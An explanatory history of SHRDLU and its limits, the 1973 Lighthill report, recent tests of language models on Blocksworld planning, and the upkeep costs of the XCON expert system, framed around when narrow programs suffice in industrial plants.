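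The user's definition described only the result. It didn't mention clearing the cubes or even require the pyramid to go on top, so these steps had to come from the procedures Winograd had written for stacking. The program could respond to a request he had not foreseen because the new word combined objects and relations he had already described, and he had already written a procedure for each movement. It could not have built a steeple defined as two cubes glued together, because it had no procedure for gluing.

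SHRDLU wrote a short program for each sentence and then ran it. It used its facts to check whether the sentence made sense, but it had no separate verifier to check the resulting program before the hand moved. This was reasonable in a simulation, where a bad plan could do no physical damage.

### What people could read and what they could prove

SHRDLU accepted a variety of sentences, but it was a narrow system because users could ask it only to move, describe or discuss a few toy objects. It was also much easier to inspect than a trained neural network, because its knowledge consisted of procedures that a programmer could read. MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL) still lists the files that contain these procedures. Users who couldn't read the code could ask SHRDLU in English why it had done something.

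SHRDLU had no procedure for examining its other procedures, which Winograd notes ultimately determined what it could do. When the user asked whether a pyramid could be supported by a block, the program found an example in the scene and answered "yes". When asked whether a pyramid could support another pyramid, it had no example in the scene and could not check its procedures, so it answered "I don't know". The user then told it to stack up two pyramids. It tried, failed and replied "I can't".

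The abstract of Winograd's thesis says the program has "a simple model of its own mentality". That model covered the program's plans and past actions, but not the limits of its abilities. SHRDLU could explain why it had moved a block but could not work out in advance that a certain arrangement was impossible. Safety engineers mostly need the second kind of answer, because they want to know before the program runs whether a valve can ever open at the wrong time.

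The gap was partly a consequence of writing knowledge as procedures. In logic, someone could state that no pyramid can support anything:

for every x and y, if x is a pyramid, then x cannot support y.

A program with this statement in its list of facts could answer the question about pyramids immediately. In SHRDLU, the limitation was only implicit in the instructions for stacking and placing objects. Winograd had a good reason to accept this drawback. He told an audience in 1974 that the logic-based systems of the time usually handled fewer than a hundred facts, because they spent so long searching for facts to combine. A procedure could avoid that search by specifying what to do next.

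He also accepted that he could not prove the program understood words correctly. In his view, the meaning of each concept depends on its connections with all the others, and people do not build concepts from a fixed set of simple elements. He wrote that with such a complex notion of a concept, "we are unable to prove anything about meaning in the usual mathematical" sense. He judged the approach by how well the program modelled understanding, and offered the dialogue as his main evidence.

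The dialogue was good evidence that the parts of the program worked together. According to Winograd, the program did not rely on patterns added specially for the dialogue. But the dialogue's 1973 version has only 44 numbered inputs, and testing could never have covered everything a user might type. A vocabulary of 200 words allows about 10²³ ten-word strings. Even if only one in a billion made sense, a tester who spent five seconds on each of those would need about 16 million years.

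Winograd's remark about proof applies to meaning, and doesn't rule out proofs about what the hand could do. For example, someone could try to prove that his procedure for clearing the top of an object X always stops. The procedure checks whether X supports anything. If it finds an object, it removes that object and checks again, until nothing is left. The proof might show that each round leaves one fewer object on X, which is true if X is a block and there is room elsewhere for the removed objects.

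But the procedure gets rid of an object by putting it on the table. If X is the table, the object returns to the surface the program is trying to clear, and the procedure as Winograd draws it could run forever, though he may have prevented this elsewhere in the program. His diagram has only a few boxes, so anyone can find the problem by reading it, but only if they think to ask about the table. Someone attempting the proof would have to consider that case, because the proof fails there.

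## Why SHRDLU did not grow beyond its blocks

In 1973, researchers at MIT's AI laboratory expected programs like SHRDLU to lead within a few years to machines that could follow spoken or typed orders about real equipment. Minsky and Papert (1973) set out their plans and expectations in *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973*, a funding request to the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). They called SHRDLU the latest clear breakthrough in getting computers to understand English.

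Minsky and Papert's main milestone was a computer with cameras and mechanical hands that could repair a circuit board. A person would tell it that a diode was probably faulty, perhaps the third in the row on the left, and ask it to check the diode and replace it if necessary. The computer would have no diagram of the board and no special marks to guide it, and the person could word the order any way a human technician would understand. Other milestones included making a cup of instant coffee and extending SHRDLU by describing the extension in English. They gave no dates but wrote that they would be surprised if any milestone took as much as three years.

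Minsky and Papert were confident because they thought intelligence consisted of many separate parts that researchers could build one at a time. They guessed informally that it had fewer parts than an Apollo moon mission had subsystems, and that the laboratory had already considered a significant fraction of them. Several students were rewriting parts of SHRDLU in a newer language, CONNIVER, so that it could deal with hypothetical situations and a larger world. Other groups were using SHRDLU to pass English questions to practical programs, although Minsky and Papert noted that this did not extend what SHRDLU could do.

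SHRDLU never got beyond its microworld, but Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who writes about AI forecasting, warns against calling researchers' confidence in it foolish. In *SHRDLU, understanding, anthropomorphisation and hindsight bias*, he points out that they knew exactly how simple the program was. When something so simple appeared to understand English, they could reasonably conclude that understanding was less complicated than people had thought. The best evidence against this conclusion came only later, when the approach failed in more general settings.

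Armstrong's defence justifies the general hope better than the three-year limit. SHRDLU read its scene from a perfect list, so its success was no evidence of how soon a computer could recognise a diode among shadows and reflections. Some people were also more cautious at the time. James Lighthill harshly criticised much of the field in a 1973 report to a British research council. In his 1974 lectures, Winograd warned that people tend to read their own ideas into a program's replies, and that a good reply may come from a trick written to produce it.

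### What Winograd thought was missing

In the same lectures, Winograd listed things SHRDLU could not do. It accepted only a narrow range of new facts, and it could not handle hypothetical statements. For example, it had to try stacking two pyramids to discover that it couldn't. A plant operator who asks what would happen if a valve closed needs an answer without closing the valve, because trying it would be dangerous.

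Winograd thought two deeper problems mattered more. One was that the parser always controlled the process, and the other programs only checked what it proposed. People are more flexible. They can imagine an accident from the words "skid, crash, hospital" without any grammar, but they have to rely on grammar to understand "Then the other one did the same thing to it", because its individual words carry little meaning. Winograd compared this to doing a jigsaw, in which a person sometimes looks for a shape and sometimes for a colour. SHRDLU always tried the shape first and used the colour as a check. He said much work remained before anyone could write programs in which several processes cooperated without one controlling the rest.

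The other problem was that SHRDLU had almost no model of the person it was talking to. Winograd illustrated this with someone who says, "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke." Grammar and word categories slightly favour the bottle as the thing that broke, but the sentence before can settle the matter either way:

- If the speaker has just asked for the tool box, the table broke. Nothing in a tool box would mend a bottle.
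- If the speaker has just asked for the furniture polish, the bottle broke. It would be silly to polish a broken table, but sensible to polish one that has had a corrosive drink spilled on it.

To reach these answers, a listener needs to know what people keep in tool boxes, what Coke does to furniture and that liquid spills out of a broken bottle. The listener also has to assume that the second sentence explains the first, and to judge what the speaker would have left out. For example, the speaker could want the polish to hide a repair they had made to the broken table. Winograd thought a listener would reject this reading because a speaker who meant it would almost surely have mentioned the repair.

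SHRDLU's closest equivalent to a sense of what is plausible was its assumption that users don't ask questions they can already answer. Winograd said that such rules covered only a tiny part of the knowledge people use, and that a speaker can easily cancel them. If a story begins "I just had the craziest dream", most ideas about what is plausible no longer apply.

### Three explanations for the failure

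The simplest explanation is that ordinary conversation requires too much knowledge for anyone to write down. In the Coke bottle example, two short sentences depend on facts about tools, drinks and furniture. Minsky and Papert recognised the difficulty but expected the amount of knowledge to be manageable. They wrote that science had neglected common-sense knowledge, such as the fact that a person can rearrange a full box to make room, because everyone already has it.

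The variety of facts a program needs matters more than their number. Winograd described LUNAR, a program from the same period that answered geologists' questions about moon rocks. Its database covered many samples but held only a few kinds of information about each, such as where astronauts had found it and what it was made of. LUNAR would have needed no new kind of knowledge to handle another thousand rocks, but adding furniture polish to SHRDLU's world would have required facts about liquids, surfaces, damage and people's reasons for cleaning things.

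A second explanation is that each new procedure disturbs the old ones. Winograd said in 1974 that designers should ideally be able to add a fact without considering how it interacts with others, but that this isn't possible in any realistic system. An earlier MIT program, SIR, had the same problem. It could handle relations such as "is part of" and "owns", but it needed special code for questions that combined two relations. Five relations form 10 pairs, while 50 form 1,225. If even a small share of the pairs need special code, each addition takes more work than the last.

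Programs based on formal logic avoid much of this, because each statement is true regardless of what else is in the list. But they are slower. Winograd said that doubling the number of facts squares the running time, so a search that took 1,000 steps with 50 facts would take a million with 100. SHRDLU's procedures made it faster, but also made its knowledge harder to separate into independent parts. *The problem with SHRDLU*, a University of St Andrews lecture slide, also lists the mixing of language processing with planning among the program's problems, along with the difficulty of drawing general lessons from it.

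There is also evidence against this explanation. David McDonald, Winograd's first research student at MIT, rewrote much of SHRDLU with three colleagues and added a few new ideas. In *SHRDLU resurrection* (2002), a web page of people's memories of the program, he recalls that the new version was "utterly robust". If he is right, a small team could safely revise the procedures as long as it stayed within the blocks world. A record of how long each extension took would help distinguish the two explanations. If the amount of knowledge was the only difficulty, the hundredth addition should have taken about as long as the tenth.

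The third explanation is that some understanding cannot be written as facts or procedures. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic of AI, argued that a rule can't determine every situation in which it applies. A second rule could say when to use the first, but it would need a third, and so on. In his view, people avoid this regress because they live in the world and already have a practical sense of what matters in a situation. The Coke bottle example fits this account well, because a rule that people want polish for an undamaged table fails if the speaker has repaired the table, and a rule about repairs fails if the speaker is describing a dream.

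Winograd came to accept much of this view. He and Fernando Flores, a Chilean philosopher, criticized AI in *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986). When the maintainers of *SHRDLU resurrection* asked him in 2004 how SHRDLU had influenced him, he said that his attempts to extend it beyond microworlds had been "the key opening" to the philosophical views he developed with Flores, and that fundamental gulfs separated it from whatever goes on in people's brains. His work also changed. In the late 1980s he and Flores worked on software to help groups coordinate their work, according to a Wikipedia passage quoted in the discussion below Armstrong's post.

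Winograd's testimony is valuable because he had tried to extend the program himself. But difficulty in writing rules does not prove that no set of rules could work, and he would have had much the same experience if the real obstacle had been the amount of knowledge. Language models can now handle a great deal of ordinary language even though no one wrote down the rules. This is consistent with Dreyfus's claim that people can't state their background understanding as rules, but it counts against any stronger claim that computers can't use that understanding.

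### Attempts to run the program again

People disagree about how well SHRDLU worked even when it was new. In *SHRDLU resurrection*, McDonald says the original "ran like a top and never broke", while another programmer, Henry Baker, remembers seeing it crash "a lot". Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist, recalls that by 1974 he could not get it to respond sensibly. They may have used different versions. McDonald remembers that Winograd, hurrying to finish before his thesis defence, changed the compiled program directly and never copied the changes into the source code. Micro-Planner, the language SHRDLU used for reasoning, relied on fixed locations inside MIT's operating system, so it gradually stopped working as people updated that system.

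Around 2000, students at the University of Missouri-Rolla converted SHRDLU to a newer version of Lisp, its programming language. *SHRDLU*, by milesd, provides a copy that runs on current computers, and *SHRDLU resurrection* offers a Windows version of the students' work. The Windows version handles many of the original sentences and reasonable variations on them, but it crashes easily. It rejects the famous request to stack up several blocks unless the user leaves out "will you please", and then it stacks only two.

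In *SHRDLU and MicroPlanner*, Swenson (2024) announced a more faithful restoration, built from MIT's own files, that runs on a simulated 1970s computer. One user repeated most of a session that Swenson had published and got the same replies. This is good evidence that the program is repeatable, but little evidence of how it handles new sentences.

Swenson also tried the commands from an old scripted demonstration of SHRDLU and reported the results in *SHRDLU Source Code?*, a discussion that Jones (2024) started. Most of the replies matched the script exactly. But the program did not understand some commands, including ones with "to the left of" or "to the right of", although its dictionary contained these phrases. Swenson had not yet found the cause. He noted that parts of the code catch internal errors and continue running, so a programming fault can produce the reply "I don't understand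 that". A user who sees this reply can't tell whether the sentence was beyond the program's abilities or triggered a fault in the code.

The demonstration replayed a recorded script instead of running SHRDLU. Swenson reports that Winograd told him the replies had all come from the real program, though possibly over several sessions with corrections in between. Perhaps no single version produced them all.

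These failures are only weak evidence that SHRDLU was too tangled to grow, because lost changes and newer versions of Lisp could explain most of them. They are more relevant to an industrial plant, which may keep the same control program for decades. A readable program is useful only if the text matches what the machine is running. An engineer who corrects a controller during an emergency and never updates the stored copy creates the same problem McDonald describes.

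### How current models do with blocks

Researchers now use the blocks world, called Blocksworld, to test planning. They give a system a formal description of the blocks, the permitted actions and the desired arrangement, and ask for a sequence of actions that produces it. The systems tested are usually classical planners, programs that search for such a sequence in any problem described in the right format. Planning was only part of what SHRDLU did, and these tests leave out most of the language understanding, which nobody managed to extend.

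Language models were very poor at planning until recently. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp tested several generations of models on 45 new Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks, and on seven other kinds of planning problem. GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 problems and GPT-4.1 solved 20. Newer models did much better, and Corrêa and colleagues have since extended those results. Each model had one attempt at each problem, without other software, while each planner had up to 30 minutes.

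The researchers also replaced every name in the problems with a random string to test how much the models relied on familiar words. A command to unstack one block from another might become "xq7 b3k m9t". The table gives the number of problems solved in each version.

| System | Blocksworld (of 45) | Blocksworld, disguised | All problems (of 360) | All problems, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA (planner) | 28 | 28 | 204 | 204 |
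| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 29 | 29 | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 12 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35 | 39 | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 31 | 245 | 231 |

The planners' scores stay the same because they don't use the meanings of names. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems in total when the names were disguised. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised Blocksworld anyway, so memory of similar problems may have helped it there. But it also did nearly as well on four kinds of problem that it never recognised. The general models were not better at everything. On problems about coordinating planetary rovers, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 of 45, while LAMA solved 34.

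Two other comparisons favour language models more strongly, but both used difficult conditions for the planners. *SafeGen-LLM* reports a test on 48 Blocksworld problems that its researchers chose because they were very complex. In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved all 48, while two planners with a limit of 300 seconds solved 22 and 13. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, tested Gemini 3 Pro, a product of their own employer, Google DeepMind. They looked at whether it found the shortest plan, which for most of their problems has

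2 × (number of blocks on top of the goal blocks) + 2 × (number of goal blocks − 1)

actions. The first term is the cost of moving each covering block to the table, and the second is the cost of building the new tower on its bottom block. If three goal blocks have two, none and one block on top of them, the shortest plan has 2 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 10 actions.

Gemini found shortest plans for some problems with more than 100 goal blocks, while the planner LAMA began to fail or to give longer plans at about 25. When Bohnet and colleagues rewrote the problems as abstract graphs, Gemini began to fail occasionally at around 90 goal blocks and consistently after 150. In the original version, it solved about 58% of the problems in this part of the study, and only 21% with the shortest plan. Planners tend to fail once a problem passes a certain size, but Gemini could solve a large problem and then fail a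 similar one, which would be harder for a plant's operators to prepare for.

A planner is fairly general, since it accepts any problem in the right format. A program written only for Blocksworld would be simpler than a planner or a language model. It could put every block on the table and then build the required towers from the bottom up. This takes at most four actions per block, or 1,908 for 477 blocks. It always works if the required arrangement is possible, because after the first stage no block has anything on top of it. A programmer could write this in a few lines and prove it correct. The plan might be longer than necessary, and the program would be useless for planetary rovers, but a company that only had to stack blocks would have no reason to buy anything more general. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini often used the same method, though with far more computation. The planners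 they tested run on one processor core and typically finish within seconds, while the language models need large clusters of graphics processors.

Misleading names still cause trouble for some language models. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, tested a model on much smaller problems that could be solved in at most 12 actions. It gave a valid plan for 67.5% of them with ordinary names and for 40% after the researchers renamed every property and relation. The model never declined to answer, but it produced more badly formed or impossible actions after the renaming. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a second model to choose the most confusing names it could, and cut planning performance by more than 70% in some cases. In a plant, an old label left on a re-plumbed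 valve could mislead a language model in the same way, but it would not affect a planner with an accurate description of the pipes.

One remedy is to have the language model write a formal description of the problem and a planner solve it. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) reports that disguising names greatly reduced the performance of models that planned directly, but had little effect on models that wrote the problem for other software to solve. *EvoPlan* (2026), which combines a language model with formal planning, solved 74% to 79% of disguised Blocksworld problems with the medium-sized model Qwen3-32B, while direct planning solved none. With Gemma 4 31B, it solved them all. These results support using general models to set up a problem and narrow programs to solve it. But the 2025 study found that extra constraints reduced the performance of its better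 models by more than 50% on large problems. Industrial plants have many constraints, such as two valves that must never be open together.

A more informal test comes closer to a conversation with SHRDLU. For *ChatGPT (2025) is dumber than Shrdlu (1970)*, an article in a retailer's online magazine, Lee (2025) gave the free version of ChatGPT-5 a picture of a blocks scene and asked it to move things. ChatGPT put the blue block in the box, but the new picture had lost a red block and turned pyramids into cones. Later it described a blue pyramid as resting on the blue block, which the picture did not show. SHRDLU avoided such mistakes by using one record of the scene for both its replies and its pictures. Lee tried only a few commands, and the fault may lie in how ChatGPT draws pictures, so the test can't show that the model misunderstood the commands. A developer could also give a language model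 a record like SHRDLU's.

### Keeping a plant closed

SHRDLU failed as a route to open conversation, but a factory can often do without such conversation. Minsky and Papert's repair machine had to work without a diagram, special marks or fixed forms of words, because otherwise the test would not have been meaningful for their research. A company that repairs circuit boards, however, can print a code on each board, hold the board in a fixture, look up the diagram and have a technician select "replace diode 3" from a menu. The machine then needs no general understanding of English and very little vision.

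A guarded robot cell is closed in much the same way. A fence keeps people out, a switch on the gate stops the robot if anyone opens it, and fixtures hold every part in the same place. Like SHRDLU, the robot's program can rely on its list of objects, because engineers arrange the objects to match the list. A fixed process, such as making one chemical from a consistent raw material, can also stay closed. Its controller may take millions of readings but, like LUNAR, needs only a few kinds of fact.

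The amount of knowledge needed and the lack of background understanding are therefore much smaller obstacles inside a well-designed plant. Interactions between procedures remain a problem, because a new control loop can disturb an old one even when engineers know every pipe and valve.

Wear gradually undermines this closed world. Suppose a gripper can pick up a part that is up to 2 millimetres out of place, and wear in the conveyor moves the parts by another 0.1 millimetres each week. The program works for 20 weeks and then starts to drop parts, although nobody has changed it. An inspection every ten weeks or a sensor that measures the error would prevent this, but engineers have to know what to measure. If the gripper's rubber pads harden, parts may slip even though every position reading is correct.

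New raw material can be worse, because it may introduce something the program cannot represent. A refinery's controller might measure the density and sulphur content of crude oil. A new crude could meet the limits for both but contain a contaminant that slowly blocks the heat exchangers. SHRDLU stopped and prompted the user when it reached the unknown word "steeple", but an unknown contaminant may not trigger any alarm. The refinery can keep its domain closed by refusing any crude it hasn't tested, though it may then miss a cheap one. A waste-sorting plant doesn't have this choice, since its raw material is whatever people throw away.

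People are the hardest to fit into a closed description. An operator may wedge open a gate or disable a switch to save time, and the robot's program then relies on a fence that no longer protects anyone. Staff also need to tell each other about problems that no menu lists. A technician might write, "It's making that noise again, same as after the last shutdown." To work out which machine, which noise and what happened after the shutdown, the reader needs the kind of background knowledge that Winograd's listener needed for the broken bottle. A form with fixed boxes would be easier for a narrow program to read, but it might leave the technician nowhere to mention the noise. The plant could instead have a language model interpret the note and suggest what to inspect, without giving it control over the robot.

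## Special-purpose programs at work, from the Lighthill report to expert systems

In 1972 the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university research, was receiving more and more applications for work on AI and asked an outsider, the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill, for his opinion. After two months of reading and consulting researchers, Lighthill (1972) concluded in *Artificial Intelligence* that programs written for one job, with plenty of detailed knowledge built in, were making some progress, while programs meant to be general were not. Within a decade, companies were paying for expert systems, which apply rules collected from specialists, and could find out whether such narrow programs were worth their cost.

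### Lighthill's three categories

Lighthill divided AI research by its purpose:

- **Advanced automation** aims to replace people at specific jobs, such as reading printed characters or assembling products.
- **Computer-based study of the central nervous system** uses programs to test theories in biology and psychology.
- **Building robots** means making machines or programs that mimic human abilities without doing useful work. It was supposed to be a bridge between the other two, and it included chess programs and SHRDLU.

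Lighthill thought that automation and the study of the nervous system had produced respectable results, though fewer than researchers had hoped, and that robot building had failed to connect the two. He expected the field to split, with automation researchers moving closer to control engineers.

Lighthill judged automation as a factory owner might, by whether it did better than ordinary engineering. This was a demanding test, because Smith's Aviation had used classical control methods to build a system that landed large aircraft more reliably than human pilots. The certifying authority had required convincing evidence of a failure rate below one in ten million before approving it.

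Lighthill blamed the failure of general programs mainly on the combinatorial explosion. The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of facts or steps a program has to combine. For example, ten steps for starting a boiler can go in 3,628,800 different orders. A computer testing a million orders a second would try them all in about four seconds, but with 20 steps it would need about 77,000 years. If an engineer knows that only the last three steps can change places, the program has just six orders to test, however many steps there are.

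Donald Michie, who founded a machine-intelligence group at Edinburgh, gave figures for this effect in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973). He describes DENDRAL, a program that worked out a compound's structure from the masses of its fragments. One compound had 11,428,365 possible structures. DENDRAL's stored knowledge of chemistry reduced them to 22,366, and a second kind of measurement left only one. Michie reports that the program identified certain classes of compound better than postdoctoral chemists did.

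Lighthill also praised DENDRAL, but he regarded its dependence on human knowledge as a setback for the more ambitious kinds of AI. A chemical company would have no reason to object to that dependence. In Lighthill (1973), which printed the report with other researchers' comments, the Cambridge computer scientist Roger Needham wrote that any method would do for automation if it achieved the result and was not too expensive.

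Lighthill added a postscript about SHRDLU because the program had made some researchers optimistic again. He admired Winograd's thesis and thought it had opened a new direction in the psychology of language. But he noted that a large computer and very sophisticated programming had been barely enough for a slow conversation about a table-top. He expected the combinatorial explosion to defeat the same methods in a much wider domain. Winograd later attributed the program's limits more to its lack of knowledge about people and situations.

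Lighthill reported a general view that broad systems able to learn and to handle a large body of knowledge were unrealistic in the 20th century, and none had appeared by 2000. He thought recognising handwriting looked "completely out of reach", but programs that learn from examples now do it routinely. He was right that a program needed detailed knowledge, but wrong to assume that people would always have to supply it by hand.

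### Runways and dirt strips

John McCarthy, an AI researcher at Stanford, thought the landing system proved less than Lighthill supposed. In his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, drafted in late 1973, he pointed out that radio signals gave the aircraft's exact position and that the runway was straight and guaranteed clear. To land on an unprepared dirt strip without radio, a system would need AI to find the strip, distinguish it from a road and avoid any cows, potholes or mud.

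McCarthy also objected that Lighthill's categories left out the field's main scientific work, the study of how to represent information and solve problems regardless of the application. But he conceded that AI's practical contributions so far had mostly been by-products, such as the programming language Lisp. He also admitted that inventors of general problem-solving methods had made predictions that failed.

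Michie drew a similar contrast between going to the Moon and going to the tobacconist. He called the Apollo guidance computer's software a masterpiece, but did not count it as AI because its programmers had written a routine for every probable situation. A robot on its way to the tobacconist might find the stairs blocked or the front door locked. In his comments on the report, he argued that experimental robots were test equipment for theories of intelligence, as wind tunnels are for theories of flight.

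All three therefore accepted that ordinary programs could do very well in prepared surroundings, but they disagreed about whether research on unprepared ones deserved support. A guarded robot cell is an example of prepared surroundings, while a waste-sorting plant is closer to unprepared ones.

The report had lasting effects in Britain. Michie (1990), in *Lighthill 17 years on*, blamed it for a "shotgun divorce" between the study of human thought and the engineering of knowledge-based programs.

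### A narrow language program with real users

LUNAR answered typed English questions about Moon rocks and was used outside the laboratory. Michie reports that NASA scientists used it to query a database with a fixed format. Unlike SHRDLU's users, who had no need to know about toy blocks, geologists already had many questions about the samples and their recorded properties, so LUNAR could be useful without understanding ordinary conversation.

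Michie gives no figures for how often LUNAR answered correctly or what it cost to maintain. LUNAR is good evidence that a narrow language program could do useful work, but not that it could repay its cost.

### How XCON configured a computer

XCON provides much better evidence on costs, because a company relied on it for years and several people recorded how it changed. Digital Equipment Corporation, a US computer maker, let customers choose from hundreds of parts, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. Staff had to check each order for missing or incompatible parts and draw diagrams for the people who assembled the computer. Digital had tried and failed several times to automate this work with conventional programs.

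John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began to develop a program for the job in December 1978. It was then called R1. McDermott (1980), in *R1*, describes a typical order as having about 90 parts, from a catalogue of 420. The program consisted of rules, each with some conditions and an action. In plain words, one of them is:

*If the program is assigning devices to controllers, and a disk drive with two ports has no controller yet, and two controllers of the right type are free, then assign the drive to both controllers and record that they are a pair.*

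The program kept a description of the parts and the unfinished configuration in its working memory. It repeatedly looked for rules whose conditions were true, chose one and carried out its action. This changed the working memory, so different rules might apply next. If two rules applied and one used all the facts the other used plus some more, the program chose the more specific rule.

XCON took about 1,000 steps to process an average order, and about three rules could plausibly come next at each step. That made about 3¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁷⁷, possible sequences, far too many to search. XCON rarely had to search, because its rules contained enough knowledge to make nearly every choice correctly the first time. The main exception was some of the circuit modules, which it sometimes had to try arranging in several ways.

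Nobody specified the whole task first. McDermott learned the basics from two manuals and a few days of teaching, then had the program configure some orders and showed the results to Digital's specialists. The specialists couldn't list everything they knew in advance, but they could say what was wrong with a particular configuration and how to correct it.

In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) describe a similar style of work, exploratory programming, in which people develop the specification and the program together. They recommend it for applications that need only a small body of knowledge that rarely changes, but XCON's knowledge soon became large and changed constantly. XCON's history shows that people can build a useful narrow system without a complete specification, provided specialists can recognise a bad result. But without such a specification, no one could prove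 that the rules would configure every permitted order correctly.

### From 250 rules to 6,200

McDermott's 1981 history, *The Formative Years*, describes the program's growth until Digital took over its development. Polit's *R1 And Beyond* gives a Digital employee's account of the next few years. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, by Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), reports on the program's condition after seven years.

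| Date | Approximate number of rules | Stage of development | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Demonstration on simple orders | McDermott |
| September 1979 | 750 | Ready for formal testing | McDermott |
| June 1980 | 500 | Rewritten to remove duplication | McDermott |
| December 1980 | 850 | Corrected and given new abilities | McDermott |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | Used for all VAX-11 computers made in the US | Polit |
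| 1987 | 6,200 | Satisfactory in use but increasingly hard to change | Soloway and colleagues |

The increase from 250 rules to 750 came mostly from exceptions. The first version could already configure simple orders, and McDermott found that special situations required twice as much knowledge as the basic task. This supports the view that exceptions make up much of the work in a job. But here people could write rules for enough exceptions to make the program useful.

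Digital's formal test of the program was a poor guide to its performance in the factory. In late 1979, six specialists checked its configurations for 50 orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to correct. Many people then expected it to get at least 90% of orders right. But between May and December 1980, factory staff reported problems with about 40% of orders.

The reports had five causes, which were about equally common: wrong descriptions of parts, wrong rules, missing rules, errors in the order data and misunderstandings by the person reporting. The first three were faults in the system itself. If they accounted for three-fifths of the reports, about 24% of orders exposed such a fault. McDermott attributed this to the program having processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. The testers could read every rule, but they couldn't tell from the rules which ones were missing.

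Users also wanted things that McDermott had not planned for. About 20% of orders were incomplete, and he had designed the program to add the missing parts. A factory manager complained that the resulting diagrams were useless for assembly, because the factory built what it could from the original order while it asked the customer about the rest. McDermott and two Digital employees took less than a month's work to make the program configure such orders a second time without the additions, which solved the problem. They hardly had to change the existing rules.

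XCON's success also depended on a lucky choice of task. Digital's older PDP-11 computers had over ten times as many parts as the computers McDermott started with, and the rules for combining them were less precise. McDermott thought that if he had started with the PDP-11s, the company would probably never have adopted the program. XCON is therefore evidence of what a narrow system can do with a suitable problem, but not of what a typical company should expect.

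### The cost of keeping the rules correct

Digital needed far more people to keep XCON running than McDermott had needed to build it. Making the program good enough for its first regular use took less than one person-year. Digital then set up a group of 12, including five programmers, three people to keep the parts data correct and three to fit the program into the company's work. The group also extended XCON to other computers, so not all of its time went to maintenance. But Polit thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

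The staff also needed unusual skills. Most of the engineers in Digital's group were not AI experts, and none knew the language McDermott had used. They needed about a year and a lot of help from the university before they could take over. Digital later trained people to maintain such systems with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

By 1987, according to Soloway and colleagues, about half of XCON's rules changed every year. That is about 3,100 rules a year, or 12 every working day. Much of this work was unavoidable, because Digital kept introducing new products and even a perfectly organised program would have needed updating to handle them. But Soloway and colleagues found that the program was also becoming harder to change, which new products alone don't explain.

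One likely reason is the way XCON chose between rules. Suppose an old rule puts any disk drive in the nearest cabinet with space, and a programmer later adds a more specific rule that puts high-power drives in another cabinet. XCON will stop using the old rule for those drives, although the old rule's wording still covers them. To predict what the program will do, an engineer therefore has to know about every rule that might take precedence over the one they are reading.

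McDermott had seen signs of this problem by early 1980. Adding rules one at a time had made the program convoluted, so he and three colleagues spent about four person-months rewriting it. The new version had a third fewer rules and could do slightly more. By 1987 Digital was writing another replacement in RIME, a new language it had designed to make maintenance easier.

This history somewhat supports the idea that programs like SHRDLU become harder to extend because new procedures disturb old ones. McDermott could still add abilities to XCON easily in late 1980, when it had fewer than 1,000 rules, but Digital was struggling to do so by the time it had 6,200. The comparison isn't exact, since different people made the changes and nobody published how many hours each change took.

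### Whether XCON saved money

Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon*, a set of course notes, says that XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95% to 98% accuracy and saved an estimated $25 million a year. A University of Auckland course text puts the savings at about $40 million a year, a figure it attributes to Digital itself, and adds that the system cost many millions. Neither text explains how the savings were calculated.

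Most of the detailed accounts also come from people with close ties to Digital, which paid for McDermott's development work and employed Polit. In *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, Barker and O'Connor (1989) look back on a decade of work as members of the company's expert-systems team. They were well placed to know what had happened, but they also had an interest in the work's success.

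Still, XCON would probably have paid for its maintenance even if the true savings were much smaller. If each of the 3,100 annual rule changes took two working days, including tests, Digital would have needed about 28 people working 220 days a year. At $100,000 per person, they would have cost the company $2.8 million a year, or about a ninth of the lower savings estimate.

The same team would be far too expensive for a program that saved $1 million a year. XCON was worth so much maintenance because it handled a large, valuable task that came up many times a day. It is therefore weak evidence that special-purpose programs would be worth maintaining for the thousands of small tasks for which a company might want a general-purpose system.

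### Rules for running a kiln

Rules for a physical process can stay useful longer than rules about a catalogue, because the physics does not change with each new product. Around 1980 the Danish equipment maker F.L. Smidth began selling a cement kiln controller based on human operators' rules of thumb. A typical rule might be to reduce the fuel slightly if the oxygen is low. The controller used fuzzy logic, which treats "low" as a matter of degree instead of drawing a sharp line between low and normal, so the fuel would change gradually as the oxygen fell.

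Later versions of the product combined the operators' rules with model predictive control. The rules still needed attention when a plant changed its fuel or raw material, but kiln owners make such changes less often than Digital changed its catalogue.

### Why the name disappeared and the methods survived

Many companies stopped using expert systems, and XCON's history suggests why. Each system needed someone who understood both the rule language and the work the rules described. If that person left, the rules soon went out of date. Polit warned that any system without regular updates would quickly become obsolete. A large company might train a replacement for a system worth millions of dollars a year, but a small factory would be more likely to go back to asking its most experienced employee.

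The software that applies the rules was easier to maintain than the rules themselves. A rule engine finds the rules that match a situation and carries them out, whatever their subject, so its developer can sell the same engine to many customers, fix each fault once and share the cost among them. The same is true of planners and optimisers. Each customer still has to maintain its own rules or description of the plant, but can often do so without employing an AI specialist.

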